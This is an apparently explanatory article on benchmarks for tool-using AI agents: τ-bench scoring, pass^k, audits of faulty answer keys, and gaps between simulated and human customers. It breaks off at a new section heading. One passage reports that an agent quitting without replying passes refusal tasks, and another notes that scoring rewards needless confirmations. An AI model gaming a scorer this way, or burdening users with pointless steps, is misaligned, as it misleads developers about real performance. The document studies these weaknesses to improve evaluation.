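# Benchmarks that test whether tool-using AI agents serve their users' preferences as well as complete their tasks

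## How tool-using agents are tested and what task success leaves out

A tool-using agent is a language model that carries out requests made in ordinary language by calling functions, apps or web pages, reading what comes back and deciding on the next step. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. In their survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trace how scoring moved from function-call correctness (whether the model wrote a valid call with the right arguments) to end-to-end task success. Task success means that the outcome meets the benchmark's fixed specification, whatever the user thought of the interaction. Some newer benchmarks also test whether the agent found out what the user wanted, respected it, and worked in a way that suited them.

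Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for an earlier flight home on Friday. The agent calls one function to look up her reservation and another to list Friday's flights. Two flights fit her request, a direct one at 7:00 and a cheaper one at 10:30 with a stop. She hasn't indicated which she prefers, so the agent asks, and she picks the direct one. The agent checks the airline's rules on changing her kind of ticket, tells her the price difference and, once she agrees, calls a function to change the reservation. Her original request was underspecified, meaning that it left out something the agent needed to know to act correctly for her.

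To run this case as a test, without a real customer or a real airline, a benchmark needs five parts:

- tools, the functions the agent may call. Some only read (look up a reservation) and others write (change it, cancel it, charge a card);
- an environment, usually a database plus the code behind the functions, which starts every trial with the same contents;
- a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer and answers the agent's messages;
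- hidden instructions, which tell the simulated user who the customer is and what she wants. The agent doesn't get them, and can learn about the direct flight only by asking;
- a scorer, which decides at the end whether the trial counts as a success.

### τ-bench

τ-bench, which the software company Sierra released in June 2024, has all five parts in a simple form. It covers two kinds of customer service. The retail domain has 115 tasks over a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline domain has 50 tasks over 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. In each the agent has 12 or 13 functions, about half of which write to the database.

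Each domain also has a policy, a document of rules that the agent must follow even when the customer wants something else. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon study that audited τ-bench, cites some typical rules. A shopper may exchange an item only for a different option of the same product. The airline may give a passenger a certificate as compensation for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation. In many tasks, the correct action depends on such a rule, and sometimes the agent should refuse the request.

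The simulated customer works from a short script. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each task includes a persona with the customer's identity, history and preferences (frequent flyer status, for example) and an instruction stating the goal. The simulated customer reveals these details in conversation, as a person might.

Each task has a reference sequence of function calls. Running it on a fresh database produces the expected final state, and after the conversation a program compares the actual database with the expected one. On some tasks, the program also searches the agent's messages for required text, such as a figure the customer asked for. An agent that meets these checks passes even if its function calls differ from the reference sequence.

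This comparison is fair only if each task has one correct final database state. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain in *τ²-Bench* that τ-bench relies on carefully worded instructions to help limit each task to a single solvable path. τ-bench therefore tests some preferences. If the script calls for a direct flight and the agent books one with a stop, the reservation is wrong and the trial fails. But it tests only preferences that a task author selected and that affect the database's final state.

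### pass^k

Language models vary from run to run, and a company that puts an agent in front of customers cares whether it works every time. τ-bench therefore reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. If $c$ of $n$ trials of a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. The denominator counts the ways of picking $k$ trials out of the $n$, and the numerator counts the picks in which every trial succeeded.

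If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials of a task, its mean success is 0.75. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight trials and 15 ways to pick four successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power instead gives 0.32. This shortcut overestimates on average when trials are few, because chance variation in the observed success rate $c/n$ raises the average of its fourth power. Two agents with a mean success of 0.75 across all tasks can also differ in pass^4, depending on how their failures are spread. An agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 0.75, while one that solves each task in 6 of 8 trials has a pass^4 of 0.21.

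When τ-bench came out, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%.

### What τ²-bench changed

In τ-bench, only the agent has tools, and the simulated customer can only talk to it. In June 2025, Barres and colleagues added a telecom domain in which the customer also has 30 tools for operating a mock phone. The agent can switch on roaming from the company's side, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to explain how to do it. A program builds the tasks by combining small faults that have known fixes. It produces 2,285 combinations, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

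τ²-bench also allows more kinds of check. A task can require that some condition holds at the end (the phone has service), that particular calls appear in the record, or that a plain-language statement about the conversation is true, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause. The last kind could in principle cover how the agent treated its customer. The telecom tasks use only the first.

Agents struggled to guide customers. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. When Barres and colleagues let it operate the phone itself instead of guiding the customer, its success rate on telecom tasks rose by 18 percentage points, and o4-mini's rose by 25. Agents also tended to do better with a patient 41-year-old office administrator than with an easily flustered 64-year-old retired librarian.

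Annotators read conversations from each domain and found that the simulated customer made mistakes in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telecom ones. The mistakes were serious enough to make the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rates to the mock phone, since a simulated customer that must read the signal bars from a device has less room to invent things.

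### What audits found

A program can compare two databases without judgment, but somebody has to write the expected database and can get it wrong. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every τ-bench task by hand and concluded that errors in the answer key capped scores at about 70% in the airline domain and about 92% in retail. In one retail task, the key includes exchanging an item for itself, which the policy forbids. In one airline task, it includes giving a $150 certificate to a passenger who doesn't want to change or cancel anything. The policy forbids this too, so an agent that follows the policy fails the task.

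They also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions to be underspecified. For instance, a simulated customer has to pay with "the credit card" when there are two cards on file and the answer key accepts only one. This fault especially matters when testing for preferences, because if the script doesn't say which card the customer wants, even a good clarifying question gets an arbitrary answer and the score depends on luck.

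Correcting the airline tasks raised the scores of three models and moved GPT-5 from last among them to first. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.3%, Qwen3-Thinking 49.3% and GPT-5 45.3%. On the corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, GPT-5 scored 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking 58.5%.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) exposed a different weakness in τ-bench. In some tasks the agent should refuse the request, for example when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, so an agent that quits immediately without replying passes. Such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks, while GPT-4o scored about 35% on the airline tasks when τ-bench launched. Because the do-nothing agent gets the same result every time, its pass^k on the airline tasks stays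 at 38% for every k.

Later users of τ-bench have mostly acted on these findings. Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, and Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranks agents on the other 26. In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which includes Amazon's corrections and others.

### Scores in 2026

Strong models now succeed most of the time on repaired tasks. The best agent on Princeton's 26 clean airline tasks scores 83.1%. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement reports that text agents that reason before answering score about 85%. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, May 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, a small and fast model for its time, scored between 82% and 94% on the three τ²-bench domains.

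Agents still failed many harder tasks of the same type at those dates. Keren and colleagues generated new tasks for the same three domains, with longer and more varied sequences of calls, vaguer customers and decoy records in the database. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell to between 28% and 61%. Sierra added a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.2, the best model in the March results, succeeded on about 25% of those tasks, and on 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. So there is room for harder outcome tests, but even a score of 90% on one would not show whether a model is pleasant to deal with.

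### Two agents, one database

The customer who wants to fly home earlier on Friday could give her request to two different agents. This time she includes every detail in her first message: she wants the direct flight this Friday, paid for with the card on the booking. The first agent looks up the reservation and the flights, sends one message with the new time and the price difference, asks whether to go ahead, and makes the change when she says yes. The second agent asks her to confirm six things, one at a time: that she wants to change the flight, the date, that she wants a direct flight, the departure time, the card, and whether it may proceed. She says yes each time, although five of the six answers were already in her first message or in the database.

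Both agents make the same function call and leave identical reservations, so both pass the state check. If they do this reliably, they also have the same pass^k, even though most people would rather deal with the first agent.

A benchmark scored this way can also favor the second agent. Cuadron and colleagues required the agent to get the user's approval before any call that changes something, and Qwen3-Thinking's success on the corrected airline tasks rose from 58.0% to 68.7%. The design is sensible because it leaves read-only steps alone and interrupts about one turn in six. But the simulated user who gave the approvals doesn't get tired or annoyed. When the score depends only on a state check, developers have a reason to add any confirmation that might catch an error and almost no reason to remove one.

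Some evidence suggests that real people notice the difference. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) compared two versions of a browser agent that differed only in when they stopped for the user. The older version asked for confirmation and allowed intervention at any step. The newer one stopped only where a model predicted that the user would probably want to step in. Participants rated the newer version 36.8% higher on average over six questions. The result is preliminary, and participants used the newer version second, so some of the gain may come from practice.

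Some users prefer an agent that asks more questions. A nervous traveler who once ended up on the wrong flight might want to approve every detail, and an agent that asks about each one would serve him better. Subtracting a point per question would still hold every user to one fixed standard, so the scorer needs to know something about the particular user.

### Outcome preferences, interaction preferences and satisfaction

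The traveler who wants to approve every detail has an interaction preference, which is about how the agent behaves while it works. Wanting a direct flight is an outcome preference, which is about the result. An agent can satisfy one and violate the other. For example, it can book the direct flight but pester a user who wanted to be left alone, or work silently as asked but book a flight with a stop.

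Outcome preferences are the easier kind to score, because one can inspect the result. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark of collaboration between users and agents, gives each of a user's $m$ preferences a value between 0 and 1 for how well the outcome satisfies it. With these values written as $r_1$ to $r_m$, the score is

$$\text{OutcomeScore} = G \times \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m}{m}.$$

Here $G$ is 1 if the outcome achieves the goal and 0 otherwise. A booking that gets the customer home on Friday and meets three of her four preferences scores 0.75, and one that doesn't get her home scores 0 regardless of how many preferences it meets. A stricter companion measure gives credit only if every preference is fully met, so the first booking scores 0 on it. The formula is finer-grained than τ-bench's pass or fail, but the two agents above would still tie because its only input is the finished outcome.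 To tell them apart, a scorer needs the conversation and a record of how this user wanted the agent to behave.

Satisfaction is a separate measure, a rating of how good the interaction or the result seemed. It matters a good deal whether the rating comes from a participant who used the agent, someone who reads the transcript afterwards, or a simulated user. People have since taken the customer's place in τ-bench and rated their conversations. Ratings are attractive because they can reflect things that nobody wrote down as a preference, but people can only rate what they notice. A customer may be pleased with a courteous agent that charged the wrong card, or annoyed with one that correctly refused her a refund. The GAUGE study found satisfactory conversations in which the task had failed.

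### The argument of "Completion ≠ Collaboration"

So far we have assumed that the customer knows what she wants from the start. In *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, which also appeared as *Completion ≠ Collaboration*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption is wrong for much real work. People revise their goals as they learn, so a client who asks for investment advice may discover halfway through that she misjudged her tolerance for risk. Requests also often state only part of what a person wants. A tourist who asks for a week's itinerary in Rome also wants to understand what is worth seeing and why, and a student who asks for homework answers needs to be able to solve the next problem alone. An agent that treats the first message as the full specification can complete the task and still be of little use.

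They illustrate this with five cases, mostly constructed scenarios rather than measurements, and propose to track two quantities over a conversation: the effort the user puts in, and the utility that user and agent achieve together. A good agent, on this view, needn't minimize the user's effort, but it should turn effort into value. Write $U_k$ for the utility after round $k$. Three measures follow, each averaged over tasks:

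- overall utility, the highest $U_k$ reached at any point;
- refinement gain, that maximum minus the utility of the first draft;
- usability drop, the utility at the point where a user with limited patience would give up, minus the utility at the end of the full conversation. It is negative when impatient users miss out.

Shen and colleagues tried this on travel planning, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. They measured effort by the number of rounds and utility by the quality of the current plan. Plans improved for about five rounds and then leveled off. Working with the user often helped little. GPT-4o's plans ended at 0.479 with a simple collaborative set-up, against 0.518 when it worked alone. Shen and colleagues write that collaboration consistently beats working alone, but their own table doesn't support this. They also compared two versions of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, one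 of which had an extra step for deciding whether to involve the user. Overall utility was nearly the same, at 0.680 and 0.681, but the usability drop was 20.6% for the simpler version and 34.9% for the other. A user who loses patience would get noticeably less from the second version, and a score based on the best plan reached wouldn't show this.

The experiment gives good support for measuring the process as well as the outcome, but weaker support for any particular way of doing so. Counting rounds treats a welcome question and a pointless one as the same effort, and the experiment covers a single domain with no human participants, as the authors acknowledge. It also still measures utility as the quality of the plan and doesn't measure the tourist's understanding of Rome, which was central to the argument.

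### Why keep a strict outcome score

The state check is still worth keeping. It is objective because it doesn't rely on the opinion of a reader or language model, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes it as rigorous and deterministic for that reason. It is also cheap. Barres and colleagues put the cost of running all 279 τ²-bench tasks once at about $40, including the simulated customers. Repeating the check on the same final database always gives the same result, which matters for pass^k because inconsistent scoring would look the same as inconsistent performance by the agent. An agent also can't pass just by sounding convincing. Sierra makes this point about the banking tasks, where success depends on whether the agent opened the dispute or froze the card.

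Each of these strengths has limits. The verdict is only as reliable as the answer key, and the simulated customer makes mistakes in the conversation that precedes it. Keren and colleagues, who use the final-state score, acknowledge that it does not measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction. They add that for most τ-bench tasks, the main score excludes even the optional extra checks. Shen and colleagues say that some tasks suit full automation because the user has little to contribute.

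The most sensible approach seems to be to keep the outcome score and report the preference measures separately. A combined score would let an agent make up for a wrong booking by being polite. It would also hide which of the two had improved when the total went up, which a developer needs to know when deciding how often the agent should ask for confirmation.

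## τ-bench repeated with people in place of simulated customers

A language model plays the customer in τ-bench, so a high score shows that an agent can serve a language model. Two studies from 2026 used people as the customers instead. The larger, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), recruited 451 US adults through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and kept the agent (GPT-5.2), the databases and the scoring fixed. Three separate groups each worked through all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations.

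Each participant read the customer's script in a side panel, typed messages to the agent and ended the conversation when they thought the task was finished. They then answered a survey about whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, whether it asked too many questions, how much effort the answers took, and whether they would use it again. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. Four of these models had extra training to imitate users or sound human.

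The researchers used GPT-5 to screen the participants' conversations and kept only those in which it judged that the person had followed the script and answered the survey carefully. This probably removed some of the least cooperative participants, so the remaining group may be more cooperative than the full group that signed up.

### The User-Sim Index

To measure how closely a simulated user resembles people, Zhou and colleagues average six components into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. Four components concern behavior:

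- communication style, such as message length, politeness and punctuation;
- information pattern, meaning how much the customer gives away and how early;
- clarification, which covers hedging, asking questions and pushing back;
- error reaction, which covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

Programs count these features by matching words and patterns. If a feature has the value $M$ for the simulated user and $H$ for people, its score is

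$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100.$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a politeness marker, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of about 7. The score for each behavioral component is the average of its feature scores.

The fifth component uses calibration error (ECE), which measures whether the agent succeeds equally often with simulated users and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth, written Eval, measures how closely the model's survey ratings match the participants' ratings of the same conversations. With the behavioral components written as $D_1$ to $D_4$,

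$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}.$$

These are the results for people and four of the 31 models:

| Who played the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
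| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

The 92.7 in the row for people comes from comparing the three groups of participants with one another, so it is a realistic ceiling. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to it. The largest shortfall is in style, where no model scored above 61. More capable models were not generally more lifelike. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. HumanLM-opinion, one of the four specially trained models, came last.

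As a simulated user, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same calibration error as people but behaved very differently from them. A simulated user can therefore produce about the right success rates through conversations that people would not have.

The index gives each component equal weight by assumption. The Dice score depends only on the ratio of two values, so a feature scores 67 whether it occurs in 1% of people's messages and 2% of a model's, or in 30% and 60%. The behavioral components compare averages over many conversations, so a model could match every average without playing any individual customer convincingly. Zhou and colleagues advise reporting the components separately.

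### Terse people and obliging simulators

In one retail script, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The participant who played the customer opened with the product and the complaint, and answered a request for name and ZIP code with just "Daiki Johnson 80273". When asked which order it was, the participant wasn't sure. The conversation took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o played the same customer. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, volunteered that it couldn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message.

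In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. When asked for confirmation, the human participant replied just "No" and then wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologized, asked the agent to help find the right trip, and told it to add three bags to the booking in question. Across all its conversations, GPT-4o changed its approach or proposed an alternative in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These figures cover all messages, not just those that followed a mistake, so they are weak evidence about how people react to errors.

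Simulated customers can also overact. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, and when the agent couldn't find its account in one exchange, it suggested that it might be cursed with bad luck. By contrast, UserLM-8B, another of the specially trained models, used words of certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people. It also sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

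Simulated users are excessively polite outside τ-bench too. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared how 146 people and a set of simulated users planned trips, meals, gifts or a course of study with a chat assistant. They classed the user as polite in 4.7% of the human conversations and 99.8% of the simulated ones. People gave positive feedback in 25% of conversations and simulated users in 99.6%. People talked to several companies' models and the simulated users only to OpenAI's, but that could hardly produce differences of this size.

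Asking a model to behave more like a person doesn't reliably help. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its hedging rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its share of messages with dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. Overall, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might still work.

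### Why agents did better with simulated customers

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" because simulated customers volunteer what the agent needs, cooperate through its mistakes and never lose patience. The agent succeeded less often with the four specially trained models than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' trouble following the script rather than to realism.

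Jain and Sandhu (2026) studied only simulated customers in *UserProxyBench*, checking whether they obeyed their private instructions in 375 τ-bench-style tasks. In 24.4% of the conversations that passed, the customer had broken these instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. This early disclosure had little effect on the success rate, although in successful conversations the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average. So it may explain less of the gap than Zhou and colleagues suggest. Volunteering details matters much more for a benchmark that tests whether the agent asks the right questions, because the agent does not need to ask for what the customer has already said.

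People also make mistakes that simulated customers don't. If a participant forgets the second of two requests, the agent fails the state check however well it handled the first. The other study with people, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched for difficulty. It attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the customer alone and 24.5% to the agent alone. For failures with simulated customers, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%.

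Some of these failures occur only because the test uses a script. A real customer who asks for something and gets it has been served, even if a researcher's script called for something else. Other failures would matter in practice, because people send ambiguous messages and a good agent asks what they mean. The gap of up to 14 percentage points therefore reflects both agents' real difficulties and participants' mistakes in playing their roles, and neither study measures how much each contributes.

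### The automatic reward and the participants' verdicts

τ-bench gives a conversation a reward of 1 if it passes the automatic checks and 0 if it fails. Zhou and colleagues compared this reward with the participants' own answers about whether the agent had completed the task, and the two often disagreed. Participants judged 70.6% of the reward-0 conversations successful. They judged 33% of the reward-1 conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful. At the overall success rate of 63.6%, that comes to roughly 127 of 180 failures and 104 of 315 passes.

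Participants reported success at least as often when the reward was 0 as when it was 1. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were also nearly the same in the two groups. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward is "orthogonal" to perceived quality. This is unsurprising for the interaction ratings, but the mismatch between reported success and the reward has at least four possible causes.

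The study used the original τ-bench tasks, some of which have the faulty answer keys that the Amazon audit found, so an agent that did exactly what the customer wanted could still get a 0. Zhou and colleagues point out that the faulty tasks affect people and simulated customers alike, because both faced the same tasks. That protects the comparison between the two kinds of customer, but the faulty keys can still distort the comparison between rewards and verdicts.

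Policy refusals have the opposite effect. An agent that correctly refuses a refund earns a reward of 1, but the customer doesn't get the money. The survey had a separate answer for such refusals, "No due to a policy issue, which the agent clearly explained", and 81% of the conversations with that answer had a reward of 1. The participant's answer may be fully consistent with the reward in these conversations, and the two conflict only if we read "no" as a complaint about the agent.

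Participants also couldn't inspect the final database. The chat window showed some of the agent's intermediate steps, but a participant told that the exchange had gone through had little reason to suspect that the agent had picked the wrong variant or charged the wrong card. Finally, a participant who forgot part of the script may have been satisfied with an outcome that the program rejected.

The published figures don't show how much each cause contributes. To find out, someone would have to check the disagreements against the transcript, the policy and a corrected answer key. Until someone does this, it would be a mistake to treat the 70.6% as the share of failures that the program misjudged, or to dismiss the participants as misinformed.

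Replacing the participants' ratings with a model's doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average for the models tested, answered the same survey about the same conversations. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than participants did on a three-step scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but rated task completion slightly lower. Wang and colleagues similarly found that simulated users rated their own conversations more highly than people did. The simulated users' average scores for detail, practicality and variety were all above 1.9 out of 2, while people's averages were between 1.57 and 1.66.

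### Changing only the simulated customer

An agent's benchmark result depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues ran all the retail tasks three times with each of four models as the customer and GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers couldn't rule out that some of the increase with Sonnet 4.5 came from its having seen τ-bench during training. Jain and Sandhu found a larger effect with GPT-5.5 as the agent, where changing the simulated customer moved the mean reward by 15.2 points.

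These differences are as large as many of those between competing agents, so τ-bench scores from developers who used different simulated customers aren't directly comparable.

No simulation method has yet proved best for every model. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares methods on τ²-bench, where the success rate with people was 61%. When Llama 3.1 8B played the customer, a simulated user with no persona came closest to that figure. With Gemini, the study's own method, which builds on numerical representations of users, did much better than using no persona.

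### Calibration by difficulty

An average can be right even when the results for individual tasks are wrong. Seshadri and colleagues tested for this with 18 retail tasks. They first ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then grouped the tasks into six difficulty levels by success rate, from 0% to 100%, and took three tasks from each level. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent.

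Their calibration error is a weighted average of the gaps at each level:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|.$$

Here $s_i^{\text{human}}$ and $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ are the agent's success rates at level $i$ with people and with simulated customers, and $w_i$ is the share of people's conversations at that level. The error is zero if the two rates are equal at every level.

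With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the 50.0% with simulated customers. These overall rates are close because gaps in opposite directions partly cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. If all six levels of simulated success count about equally, these two account for more than half of the total error.

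Part of the understatement on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers defined difficulty. An agent that can solve a task 30% of the time will still fail it five times in a row in about 17% of cases ($0.7^5$). The 0% level therefore includes some tasks the agent can solve, and on new attempts the success rate can only stay the same or rise. Similarly, the 100% level includes some tasks the agent sometimes fails, so there a simulated score can only match or overstate success. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level, which suggests that five runs don't measure difficulty very precisely.

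There may also be a real difference between simulated and human customers. GPT-4o played the customer in all five runs, and if it misreads a script the same way every time, the task looks impossible. Different people read the script differently, and some get it right.

Luck in the sorting would not easily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, which is below the average for all tasks. The drop may instead reflect how much the person playing the customer has to remember. In one script from that level, the customer wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, hear every option with its price, choose the most expensive, and also exchange a garden hose for the type in another order. A person can easily lose track of one of these, while a language model keeps the whole script in its context. However, each level has only three tasks, so one awkward script can shift the result a good deal.

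The error also needs to be compared with the difference between groups of people. Even two such groups wouldn't score zero, because the formula takes absolute values and chance differences therefore add to the error. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, groups of participants differed from one another by 0.081, or about 8 points. Their version of the measure also sets difficulty by the average over all simulated customers, so a few lucky runs affect it less.

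### Dialect, age and country

Seshadri and colleagues recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English in the US. Both groups worked with the same agent on tasks from the same pool. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

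The gap was widest among participants aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates did not differ significantly between India (46.2%), Kenya (43.5%) and Nigeria (43.7%).

The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% of conversations with the other group. The two groups' messages were almost identical in length and politeness. The agent may have misunderstood the dialect, but the study can't isolate the cause because the groups also differed in race and no participant wrote in both dialects.

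Calibration error was also higher for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 compared with 11.7. The researchers compared every group with the same simulated results, so this difference comes entirely from the groups' own success rates. It still shows which group a decision based on the simulated score would serve worst.

Giving the simulated customer a nationality does not reliably reduce calibration error. When Seshadri and colleagues added a typical first name and a home city to the prompt, the error fell by 7.9 points for India, barely changed for Nigeria and rose by 8.6 points for Kenya.

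### A simulated user that favors one agent

Benchmarks mostly exist to rank agents, so a simulated user that favors one agent is especially harmful. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), a different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, tested whether existing quality checks would detect this. They started from real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps, games and designs. A language model, given a profile of each original user, replayed the session with a new agent. They then deliberately spoiled some of the replays in ten ways. In one, they told the simulated user to excuse a chosen agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback. In others, they changed the user's goal, removed requirements, ended the session early or had the user approve broken work.

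A fault counted as detected if at least one measure in a set of checks reliably gave the spoiled replays lower scores. Of three existing sets, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. All three missed the favoritism. Users who approved broken work even received higher combined scores than normal users.

The behavioral part of the User-Sim Index wasn't much better at detecting favoritism. When every replay for the favored agents was biased, the unbiased set scored higher in 58% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Human raters picked out the biased replay from a pair 53% of the time. This makes sense because a lenient customer is still believable, and the bias shows up only when one compares how the same customers treat different agents.

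Zhou, Hsu and colleagues therefore propose checking the ranking directly. A language model labels each user reaction, and an agent's score goes up when users accept its work or end the session and down when they correct or reject it. They compare the resulting ranking of agents with one based on real users. This check separated biased from unbiased sets in 99% of comparisons when all the replays for the favored agents were biased, but in only 55% when a tenth of them were. It also requires a trustworthy ranking from real users, which the team built from about 1,000 sessions per agent.

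The full set of checks detected all ten faults, but the same team designed both the faults and the checks, so a good result should be expected. One weakness is that sessions that stopped too early scored higher on the measures of average behavior. The normal simulated users talked for longer than real people, so cutting their sessions short brought the average closer to that of real people.

The team also compared how well six simulators reproduced the real users' ranking of nine agents. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. SimulatorArena's simulator did best, at 0.67, meaning it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. The simulator with the most lifelike average behavior reached 0.44, or about 26 pairs, which suggests that a simulator can behave realistically without ranking agents accurately.

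### What simulated users are still good for

None of these researchers proposes giving up simulated users, mainly because recruiting people is so expensive. It took 451 people to test one agent on τ-bench three times. A developer who wants to compare ten agents, or test a new version every week, can't recruit on that scale but can easily afford simulated runs. Repeated trials are also harder with people. Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight attempts at every task, and a person who has played a script once already knows how it goes, while a simulated customer starts afresh each time.

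Simulated users can also be adequate for broad comparisons. *HAS-Bench* (2026) compares agents that work with a user against agents that work alone. In a check on 60 tasks from six domains, involving the user improved results with every simulated user tried. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on one particular model simulating the user, but the simulated users might all share the same faults.

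A small robotics experiment in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) compared a person with a simulated user. A robot that could ask about its target succeeded in 27 of 50 tasks when the person answered and 29 of 50 when the simulated user did, even though the person's answers averaged 4.3 words and the simulated user's averaged 30.2. Unrealistic language may therefore not always lead to misleading results, but fifty tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and answering a robot's question is simpler than negotiating an exchange.

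Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers compare agents widely with simulated users, then report whether the ranking holds when people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. This seems sensible, though the smaller set would have to be large enough to detect a change in the ranking. Three conversations per task were enough to compare overall success rates, but they provide little information about any single task.

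The human studies have limits that more participants wouldn't remove. Each tested one agent, only in English, and all the participants in the larger study lived in the United States. More importantly, the participants were playing roles. Someone playing the owner of an air purifier has no money at stake and no reason to care which refund method the agent chooses, so their view of the outcome is partly a guess about what the character would think. Their view of the interaction is more direct, because they had to read the agent's messages and answer its questions themselves. Role-play is therefore better evidence about interaction preferences than about outcome preferences. It may still mislead about interaction, since a paid participant who wants to finish could find a sixth question more annoying than a traveler about to spend $400 would.

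## UserBench and AppWorld-UL: asking for what the request leaves out

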